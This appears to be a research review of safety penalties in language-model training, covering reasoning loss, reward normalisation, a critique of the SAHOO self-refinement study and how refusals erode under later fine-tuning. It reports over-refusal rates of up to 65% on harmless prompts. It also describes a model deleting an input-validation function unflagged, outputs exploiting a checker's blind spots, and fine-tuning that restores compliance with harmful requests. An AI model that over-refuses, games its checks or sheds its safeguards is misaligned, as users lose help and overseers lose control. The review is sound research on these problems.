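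Training may also have reduced the share of questions Qwen answered correctly, which the sweep alone doesn't show. With the option to abstain, the untrained model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training with a reward of 0, it got ten percentage points fewer right and almost the same share wrong, though chance could explain a drop of this size.

The effect of a given reward also depends on how the model was fine-tuned beforehand. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong, then repeated the sweep. On the medical questions, rewards from −0.5 to 0.1 made almost no difference, with 46% to 48% of answers right throughout. On hard maths problems, raising the reward from −0.8 to −0.25 cut wrong answers from 60.0% to 10.1% and right answers from 32.4% to 8.6%. They recommend rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 for multiple-choice questions,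 but across that range, right answers from Granite without this fine-tuning fell from 46.4% to zero. A reward that works for one model therefore may not work for another.

### Two weights in Certifiable Safe RLHF

In a smaller test, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares the reward and cost of individual responses under a penalty weight tuned between 3 and 10 during training and a fixed weight of 30. With the lower weights, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts became safe by the cost model's standard. With the weight of 30, every response was safe, but many had low rewards because training had also discouraged useful responses near the safety boundary.

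In theory, once the weight on a rectified penalty is high enough to enforce the limit, raising it further doesn't change the best policy. The loss of reward at a weight of 30 may have come from overshooting the limit during training. It may also have come from a limit so strict that the penalty never fell to zero, as the published threshold of −0.4 or −0.5 would imply.

The main experiment used a weight of 20, and 106 of 120 responses to jailbreak prompts were safe. The paper doesn't report average rewards for the two weight settings, which also differ in whether the weight could change during training. The results show that a heavy penalty can reduce helpfulness, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

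### Reasoning accuracy after safety training

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for a loss of general ability after safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in average reasoning reward relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. This drop may include lost ability on maths problems that the safety rule doesn't concern, so it is not quite the same as the performance given up along the trade-off curve.

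*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a large loss of accuracy on three sets of maths and science questions. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of harmful requests. The two datasets were DirectRefusal, which pairs each request with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

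| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved accuracy, leaving the model worse at these problems than before it learned to reason. This was supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, so it provides little evidence about how much adding a penalty to a task reward reduces performance.

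*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while preserving most of their reasoning accuracy across three model sizes and four reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases, such as a 14-billion-parameter model on coding, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved. These results contradict *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance.

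The wording of the safety data also affects how much performance a model loses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own outputs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% for R1-ACT, while maintaining safety. Huang and colleagues had suspected a similar effect. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and training on it lowered another DeepSeek model's score on science questions by only one point, compared with seven for s1.1-32B. But it also reduced harmful answers less in the DeepSeek model than in s1.1-32B.

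Sun and colleagues compare their reinforcement learning method, SAVeR², with baselines that include GRPO with a single reward for safe responses. SAVeR² uses several safety rewards and mixes reasoning problems into the training. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of maths, coding and general knowledge, with the average safety score in brackets.

| Parameters | Before safety training | GRPO | SAVeR² |
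|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% (31.0) | 44.2% (79.2) | 47.4% (82.7) |
| 7 billion | 65.5% (44.0) | 61.8% (78.7) | 64.8% (92.8) |
| 14 billion | 73.4% (65.8) | 72.5% (82.1) | 73.8% (94.3) |

GRPO lowered accuracy by about one to four points, a much smaller drop than DirectRefusal caused in s1.1-32B. SAVeR² scored 0.7 points lower on one model and slightly higher on the others.

SAVeR² tries to prevent the loss by changing the safety update when it conflicts with reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If their inner product is negative, a small step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

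$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

With a safety gradient $g_s = (3, -4)$ and a reasoning gradient $g_r = (0, 1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(3, 0)$. Its length falls from 5 to 3, but a small safety step no longer harms reasoning. A larger step still can, because the calculation ignores the curvature of the loss.

Without this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, instead of 93.1%. Even with it, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.8% before safety training to 33.7%. In the average across benchmarks, gains elsewhere offset less than half of that loss. Training on the added reasoning problems may also have hidden some of the damage, so a model trained on those problems without any safety reward would be a better comparison than the starting model.

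### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its maths skills but become less useful if it refuses harmless questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?". Sun and colleagues measured such refusals in models with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. SafeChain, STAR-1, R1-Act and RealSafe-R1 are supervised methods.

| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
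|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
| SAVeR² | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

Some of these models make a worse trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals than others. For instance, R1-Act refused more harmless prompts than STAR-1 and was also less safe. Adding harmless examples to SAVeR²'s training, with rewards for answering them, cut wrongful refusals by 25 points and lowered safety by only three points.

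The version of SAVeR² that kept its reasoning accuracy seems to be the one without harmless examples, since their safety scores are identical. If so, the model that lost almost no accuracy on reasoning benchmarks also refused nearly half of these harmless prompts. A developer who measured only reasoning would miss these refusals.

Stronger safety training doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports results on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers counted 225 correct responses to the harmless prompts for the new method and 221 for Safe RLHF. The new method also correctly refused 191 harmful prompts, compared with 179 for Safe RLHF. The comparison doesn't include a model without safety training.

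### When one reward hides another

Many training runs add a small reward for format to a larger one for correctness. If GRPO normalises only the total, the format reward can have little effect on training. Suppose a model makes four tool calls, each scored 3 or −3 for correctness and 1 or 0 for format.

| Tool call | Correctness | Format | Total | Advantage from total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
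|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 3 | 1 | 4 | +1.15 | +2 |
| Right, malformed | 3 | 0 | 3 | +0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formed | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, malformed | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

When GRPO normalises the total reward, the malformed but correct call gets a large positive advantage, so training reinforces its bad format. The format score changes the advantage by only 0.33. Normalising each reward within the group and then adding the results gives format and correctness equal influence.

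In the tool-call experiments from *GDPO*, separate normalisation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of well-formed outputs from 76.3% to 80.7% and its accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, averaged over five training runs. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with 0.6 points more well-formed outputs and 1.7 points more accuracy.

Adding rewards first also makes different outputs look the same, as with the safety and general scores in *RAPO*. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with the same total reward, even when their individual rewards differ.

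Separate normalisation doesn't always solve this. *GDPO* gives an example with three outputs, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and claims its method retains a signal. But the normalised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel when the rewards have equal weight. The developer has to give one reward more weight to restore a preference.

An output that breaks a constraint can also earn a positive overall advantage. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises this objection for agents that learn from five separately normalised rewards, one of them for safety. If one of two outputs breaks the safety rule but wins on the other four rewards, its advantage is 4 − 1 = +3 with equal weights.

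Giving no task reward to any output that breaks a rule would prevent this, but it can make learning harder. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a score that drops to zero after a collision or certain other violations, and its average score on ordinary scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612. Using separate constraints with adjustable multipliers instead raised the average to 0.774, but the car made less progress along its route, and that part of the score fell from 0.836 to 0.796.

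### Valid code, strict formats and length limits

An experiment in *GDPO* comes close to measuring how much task performance a model loses when it is also trained to write valid code. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on programming problems with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short. They then repeated the training with an added reward for code that compiles and runs without errors. The table shows the results averaged over four benchmarks.

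| Normalisation | Reward for error-free code | Tests passed | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | No | 60.9% | 21.0% |
| Total only | Yes | 61.9% | 14.2% |
| Separate | No | 63.4% | 19.6% |
| Separate | Yes | 62.0% | 12.8% |

The added reward cut errors by about seven points in both cases. The share of tests passed rose by one point with ordinary GRPO and fell by 1.4 points with separate normalisation. The effect on task performance was therefore small, and its direction is uncertain.

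Learning a strict output format also seemed to have little effect on accuracy in the tool-call experiments. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy, and the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 29.3% despite producing no correctly formatted outputs. In the earlier results from Lu and colleagues, training on JSON schemas lowered maths accuracy by five points for one model and raised it by three for another.

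Length limits can reduce task performance more, because they restrict the reasoning itself. Another experiment in *GDPO* trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Length reward | Normalisation | Over the limit | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| For any short answer | Total only | 2.1% | 50.2% |
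| For any short answer | Separate | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| For correct short answers only | Total only | 29.2% | 53.3% |
| For correct short answers only | Separate | 12.3% | 57.7% |

With separate normalisation, reducing violations of the limit from 12.3% to 0.2% lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, or about 0.4 points for each percentage point of violations removed. The same model became slightly more accurate on most of the easier maths benchmarks, even under the stricter reward.

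Changing the weight of the length reward had less effect than changing which answers could earn it. When any short answer earned the reward, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share. *GDPO* attributes this weak effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the share over the limit rose steadily as the weight was lowered.

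### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how much a penalty lowers task performance, researchers should compare two models with the same starting point, training data and compute, one trained with the penalty and one without. The test of error-free code comes close to this, but the length experiment compares the trained model with the model before training, which had not practised on the added maths problems. If that practice raised accuracy by five points and the length limit lowered it by five, the limit would appear to have no effect.

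Researchers also need several training runs with different random seeds. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs that differ only in their seed, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger than most of the losses for GRPO in Sun and colleagues' results. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. Small test sets add more noise. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra right answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

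Methods should be compared across a range of penalties, because a single result for each may only show that they made different trade-offs. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve school maths problems briefly, with constraints on correctness and format. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right using 257 tokens on average, while the model trained with the method from *GDPO* got 76.8% right using 127, so neither was better on both accuracy and length. The 3-billion-parameter models are easier to compare because their average lengths were similar, at 350 and 330 tokens. The model trained with Girgis and colleagues' method got 80.2% right with 98.7% correct formatting, compared with 77.0% and 91.1% for the *GDPO* method. To compare the larger models, researchers would need to vary the pressure for short answers in both methods and compare accuracy at the same length.

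## What did the SAHOO experiment show about repeated improvement cycles?

In the SAHOO experiment, a language model revised its answers to coding and maths problems up to 20 times with no recorded constraint violations, but its answers to factual questions produced 170 violations. Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same cycles without their safeguards, so the results don't show how much the safeguards helped. The experiment also didn't change the model's weights, unlike the repeated rounds of training that other researchers have studied.

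### Revising the same answer

The model was Qwen3-8B, and it worked on 63 tasks from each of three public benchmarks. HumanEval asks for short Python functions, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Each cycle had three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The framework scores the answer's quality, the share of rules it satisfies and its distance from the first answer.
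3. The framework writes a new prompt based on those scores, and the model tries again.

Only the prompt changes between cycles, so whatever the model gains from 20 attempts at one maths problem doesn't carry over to the next problem. The weights stay the same, even though the paper's notation for the model at cycle $c$, $\theta_c$, suggests a new set for each cycle. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates bounded self-refinement, which converges and can be evaluated, from open-ended recursive self-improvement. SAHOO's experiment is an example of bounded self-refinement, although the paper's title refers to recursive self-improvement.

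### A penalty without a weight

The constraint preservation score is the share of a task's $K$ rules that an answer satisfies:

$$\mathrm{CPS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[C_k(y)\text{ is true}]$$

With four rules, an answer that breaks only the rule against invented facts scores 0.75, the same score as an accurate answer in the wrong format.

The paper uses "constraint preserving loss" to mean the list of broken rules in the next prompt, with more emphasis if the violations are many or serious. There is no penalty weight $\lambda$ to set, and the model can make the same mistake on the next task.

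The framework halts a run if the score reaches zero. The paper describes a zero score as the failure of several critical constraints, but the formula gives zero only if every rule fails. An answer that breaks nine of ten rules scores 0.1, and the run continues. A model could therefore invent facts in all 20 cycles without triggering the halt, as long as it kept to the required format.

### The Goal Drift Index

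The Goal Drift Index (GDI) is a weighted average of four differences between the current answer and the first one.

| Component | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Semantic | The direction of the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) |
| Lexical | How often each token appears |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, code blocks and similar features |
| Distributional | The embeddings of recent answers and those of the original ones |

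The index measures how much the text has changed, not whether the change did harm. If the model replaces the correct month of someone's birth with a wrong one in a 20-word answer with no repeated words, the lexical component is only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural component is close to zero. If the model doubles the length of a maths solution by adding correct steps, the length feature reaches its maximum of 1.

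Drift is measured against the first answer, so a model that invents a fact in that answer and keeps repeating it shows no drift. The paper acknowledges this limitation. The KL anchor used in training has the same weakness.

The framework learns the four weights from answers that experts have marked as drifted or not. It aims to maximise the AUC, which is the chance that a drifted answer gets a higher index than one that hasn't. The published formula adds up a separate AUC for each answer, but the AUC compares two groups, so it can't be calculated for a single answer. The framework then chooses a threshold for each type of task.

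### Gain per unit of drift, and the risk of regression

The capability alignment ratio divides the gain in quality since the first answer by the drift:

$$\mathrm{CAR}_c = \frac{Q_c - Q_0}{\mathrm{GDI}_c}$$

A gain of 0.2 with a drift of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.5. The paper also defines a single-cycle version of this ratio, and recommends stopping or returning to an earlier answer if a cycle adds drift with little or no gain.

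Another rule estimates the chance that quality will fall more than $\delta$ below its previous best:

$$R = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\max} - \delta - \hat Q_{\text{next}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\hat Q_{\text{next}}$ is a forecast from a straight line through the past scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The framework raises the risk estimate if the scores are trending downward. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it issues a warning and the operator should consider pausing.

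This estimate counts steady improvement as volatility. With $\delta = 0.05$, scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give a forecast of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a risk of 6.7%. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 rise twice as fast and just as steadily, but the standard deviation doubles and the risk goes up to 10.6%. Measuring the scatter around the fitted line would avoid this.

### Results

| Tasks | Gain in quality | Constraint violations |
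|---|---|---|
| Code | 18.3% | 0 |
| Maths | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues describe the violations in truthfulness as low. The model wrote at most 1,323 answers to these questions, the total if all 63 tasks ran for the full 20 cycles after the first answer. If each answer could count as only one fabrication, at least about 7% of the answers contained one, which would exceed even a 5% limit on average cost.

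The difference between the domains fits a pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. The survey ranks the signals that guide improvement from the strongest, formal verifiers, to the weakest, a model's self-assessment, and finds that demonstrated gains follow this order. Code and maths have exact checkers, but a person or a learned evaluator often has to judge truthfulness, so the count of 170 also depends on how reliable those judgments were.

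### How much can 63 tasks show?

No violations in 63 coding tasks doesn't mean that the violation rate is zero. Suppose each task has a chance $p$ of producing at least one violation during its cycles. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

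Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 63 tasks it gives 4.8%, and the exact calculation gives 4.6%. The results for code and maths are therefore each compatible with a violation in nearly one task in twenty.

Each cycle starts from the previous answer to the same problem, so the cycles aren't independent trials. If a problem never leads the model to break a rule, 20 clean cycles provide little more information than one. Counting all 1,260 cycles (20 per task) as separate trials would therefore give a misleadingly low limit of 0.24%.

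A larger test would have been easy for maths. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and finding no violations in any of them would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.23%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the same result there could lower the limit only to 1.8%. To show that fewer than one task in 1,000 leads to a violation, researchers would need about 3,000 tasks without one.

These limits apply only to tasks like the ones in the sample and to violations that the checker detects.

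### What happens without safeguards?

The paper compares SAHOO with two hypothetical alternatives. It says drift would "likely" be much higher in an unprotected run, while a very restrictive system would hardly drift or improve at all. It calls SAHOO a "Pareto optimal" compromise between them, but Sahoo and colleagues tested neither alternative, so their results can't establish this.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) ran unprotected cycles on code in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. GPT-4o revised ten secure programs ten times each, using four kinds of request and no human review. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. Even requests to improve security introduced 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities, the fewest of the four kinds.

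*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that SAHOO lacks. GPT-5-Nano revised 24 Python and Java programs ten times for each of four kinds of request, which made 96 chains of revisions. A static analyser, a program that looks for known patterns of insecure code, counted serious vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 then looked for weaknesses that the analyser missed, such as deleted defences. The table shows how many chains ended with more problems than they started with.

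| Safeguard | More serious vulnerabilities | More hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security guidance in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Rejecting revisions with new vulnerabilities | 0% | 20.8% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

Security guidance in the prompt changed the result by only two chains in each column, which could easily be chance. Confirming an effect that small would take roughly 3,300 chains per method. Rejection eliminated the vulnerabilities that the analyser could find, but the number of chains with hidden weaknesses rose from 12 to 20, which could also be chance. In one case, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input, which the analyser did not flag. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to attempt riskier changes.

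The full system identifies the parts of a program that protect it, prompts the model to preserve them, and rejects any revision that removes the most important ones. These rejections slowed progress, and the system completed only 77% of the requested revisions. Another test gave the model the list of protected parts but rejected no revisions, and 2.5% of chains ended with more serious vulnerabilities, compared with 11.5% without safeguards. (A rate of 2.5% isn't possible with 96 chains, so this test probably used a different number.) A prompt that lists specific things to preserve may therefore work much better than general advice. SAHOO's prompts are also specific, but they mention a rule only after the model has broken it.

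These studies used security-critical programs, some with hundreds of lines. HumanEval's functions are short, and Qwen3-8B might have revised them 20 times without a violation even without safeguards. The lack of violations in SAHOO's code task could mean that the safeguards worked or that the task was too easy to need them.

### Feedback based on the right answer

A separate problem with the quality gains is that SAHOO scores each answer against a reference solution and uses the score to write the next prompt. The model therefore learns from a low score that its answer is wrong, and a user with a new question couldn't give it that feedback.

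Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much self-correction depends on knowing whether an answer is correct. They asked models to review and revise their answers to GSM8K problems. In one condition, the researchers used the correct answer to stop the revisions once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

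| Model | First answer | Stopped when right | Revised twice without the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

Revision raised accuracy only when the researchers used the correct answer. Without it, the models changed some right answers into wrong ones. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be better at finding their own errors, but SAHOO's design doesn't test that. Retrying without any feedback can also look like improvement when someone knows the answer. For example, a model with a one-in-four chance of solving a problem has a 99.7% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

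The objection is weaker for code, because developers often have tests they can run on a new program. It applies fully to maths and factual questions, where a user who already had the reference answer wouldn't need the model.

A fair comparison would also give the alternative the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, using nine responses for each. The debate got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right and the vote got 88.2%. SAHOO's maths results need the same kind of comparison, with a vote among up to 21 independent answers.

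The wording of the first prompt also affects whether revision helps. On CommonGen-Hard, a writing task with constraints, the first answer scored 53.0 and the revised answer 61.1 with an earlier study's prompts. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. The equivalent test for SAHOO would be to list every rule in the first prompt and check whether the later cycles still reduced violations.

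### Figures that disagree

The paper gives two figures for the share of its 189 tasks that converged, 27.5% (52 tasks) and 91.5% (173 tasks). If the lower figure is right, most runs did not converge, which would undermine the claim of stability.

The paper also gives the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18, perhaps because there were six tasks for each of the three domains. Either number is very small for choosing weights and thresholds. Calibration covered only three cycles, while the main runs lasted up to 20, with drift always measured from the first answer. The thresholds were therefore applied to answers that may have drifted further than any seen in calibration.

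The number 170 appears as both the count of violations and the count of regressions (drops in quality). The regression count is hard to reconcile with the reported regression rate of 0.7%, which excludes one unusual task. If that rate is per cycle, the other 188 tasks had at most about 26 regressions, and the unusual task could add no more than 20. The regression count is therefore probably wrong.

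For code, the reported capability alignment ratio is 0.671, but the mean gain divided by the mean drift is only about 0.38. Both figures can be correct, because a mean of ratios can differ from a ratio of means. Suppose two tasks both gain 0.2, one with a drift of 0.2 and the other with a drift of 0.8. Their ratios are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625, but the mean gain divided by the mean drift is 0.4. A few tasks with very little drift can raise the average ratio, so reporting both figures would help.

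One of the theoretical results is wrong as stated. The paper assumes that drift in each cycle is at most a constant $L$ times the absolute change in quality, and concludes that if quality doesn't improve on average, expected drift grows no faster than the square root of the number of cycles. But absolute changes can't cancel out. If the changes are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $C$ cycles

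$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{c=1}^{C} |\Delta Q_c|\right] = C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,C\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 20 cycles, this sum is 0.80, whereas $\sigma\sqrt{C}$ is 0.22. Under the paper's assumptions, drift can therefore grow in proportion to the number of cycles even when quality stays level. The assumption is also doubtful, because a model can rewrite an answer completely without changing its score.

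### Publication and replication

SAHOO appeared in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists it as one of 75 posters among 110 papers. According to the ICLR 2026 Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement (2026), reviewing was single-blind, meaning reviewers knew who the authors were, and the workshop was non-archival, so acceptance doesn't count as formal publication.

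No public code, corrected version or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. With the logs of each cycle, readers could resolve the conflicting counts and check whether truthfulness violations became rarer after the prompts began to list them.

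## Do the constraints survive further rounds of training?

A model can keep obeying a constraint, or even break it less often, if every round of training penalises violations, but one later round without the penalty can undo most of the effect. The evidence is thin because studies of repeated weight updates mostly measure refusals of harmful requests, over one to three rounds. None seems to have measured syntax errors or hallucination over repeated rounds of penalised training.

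Suppose a developer has trained a model not to import banned modules and now trains it on new programming tasks. The developer can keep both the penalty and the program that detects the imports, keep the penalty but replace the detector, or drop the penalty and reward only passing the tests.

### Keeping the penalty and the checker

An exact checker such as a parser works equally well however much the model changes, so a developer can use it for any number of rounds. A learned checker has blind spots, which more rounds don't remove. Suppose 10% of outputs break a rule and the checker detects 95% of these violations. If training eliminates every violation that the checker can detect, the measured rate is zero, but about 0.5% of outputs still break the rule. Later rounds with the same checker don't penalize those outputs, so if they earn more task reward than compliant ones, training makes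 them more common.

Few studies have applied one fixed standard over several rounds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSI, which compares several candidates in each round. It promotes the one with the largest gain in safety, provided it still answers harmless requests and follows instructions well enough compared with the initial model. Four models went through one to three accepted rounds, and the final tests covered known and unseen attack methods.

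The same survey describes SIGMA, which trains a model on tasks and grading criteria derived from a written specification. One round of SIGMA improved safety and preserved general ability. SIGMA changes the model's weights, and ReSI seems to as well. But in SIGMA the model judges its own answers, so if the updated model did the judging in a second round, the checker would change too.

### Retraining the checker in each round

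In 2023, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, through three rounds of Safe RLHF. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third. According to the cost model, the first two rounds mainly made responses safer, while the third mainly made them more helpful and kept most of them harmless.

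Nearly everything except the method changed between rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Alpaca-7B | Round 1 model | Round 2 model |
| Safety prompts | Public datasets | New attacks added | New attacks added |
| Responses and human labels | New | New | New |
| Cost model | New | New | New |
| Cost model's accuracy on safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
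| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The researchers wrote the new attacks themselves, looking for prompts that made the latest model misbehave. These prompts help find violations that the old data and cost model missed. The cost model's accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round, perhaps because a safer model's remaining failures are less obvious.

The KL anchor also changed each round, keeping the model close to the one that started that round. An anchor that moves this way limits drift within each round but not the total drift across rounds. If three rounds each make an output ten times as likely, the output ends up 1,000 times as likely, although the penalty in each round reflects only a tenfold change.

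In every round, the loss included a term for the original Alpaca instruction data, which helped to preserve general ability. The term's weight fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

The results show that a constraint can become stronger over three rounds when every round includes training for it. They don't show whether retraining the cost model was necessary, because Dai and colleagues didn't run the later rounds with the original one. The researchers also didn't use any round to train for a goal unrelated to safety, which is when a constraint is most likely to weaken.

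Retraining a checker also makes it harder to compare rounds. If 5% of outputs break a rule in every round, but retraining lowers the checker's detection rate from 90% to 50%, the measured violation rate falls from 4.5% to 2.5% with no real improvement. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label every model's responses to a common set of prompts. Pu and colleagues describe an extreme case in a system that revised its skills and its evaluator together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points for evaluation, one metric passed almost everything.

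### Dropping the penalty

Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune the models on their own data, which usually contains no safety examples. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests. They first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on refusals of 5,000 harmful requests and on 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

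The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, 46.4% after training on 10,000 programming examples, and 6.2% after learning to classify film reviews. When a tenth of the examples in each dataset were harmful, compliance rose to between 77% and 87%.

The loss on a maths answer is the same whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests, so training can change the weights that produce refusals without penalty. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when later training makes a model lose what it learned earlier. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use the term "safety-property erosion" for constraints that weaken over successive updates, even as task performance improves.

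The original safety training in these experiments used example responses rather than a penalty on sampled outputs. Behaviour trained with a penalty might be harder or easier to erase, but there is no obvious reason for it to survive once the loss no longer measures violations.

### Rehearsal and proximal terms

Alssum and colleagues also tested methods from continual learning, the study of how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The most successful overall was Dark Experience Replay (DER), a form of rehearsal. It stores some safety prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible token, and penalises later changes to those scores:

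$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a stored prompt, $f_\theta(x)$ the current model's scores, and $z$ the stored scores. For the maths task, Alssum and colleagues stored only 250 safety examples.

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) uses a proximal term, which penalises the distance between the new weights and the old ones:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

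The factor $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ is for safety. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i = 100$, but 0.005 if $F_i = 1$.

A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them to correct the gradient, as SAVeR² does. A-GEM's correction protects safety from task updates, whereas SAVeR²'s protects reasoning from safety updates. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data and instead keeps the model's internal state on the customer's own prompts close to the safe model's.

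The table shows the results when the customer's data contained nothing harmful.

| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests answered after code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
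| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The model trained with DER scored 2.8 percentage points lower on the 500 maths problems than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so it could be chance. On code, the DER model solved three fewer of the 164 problems. EWC had the worst results. It failed to protect refusals during maths training and more than halved the model's success rate on code. Limiting changes to the weights, as EWC does, seems to work much less well than measuring the behaviour itself.

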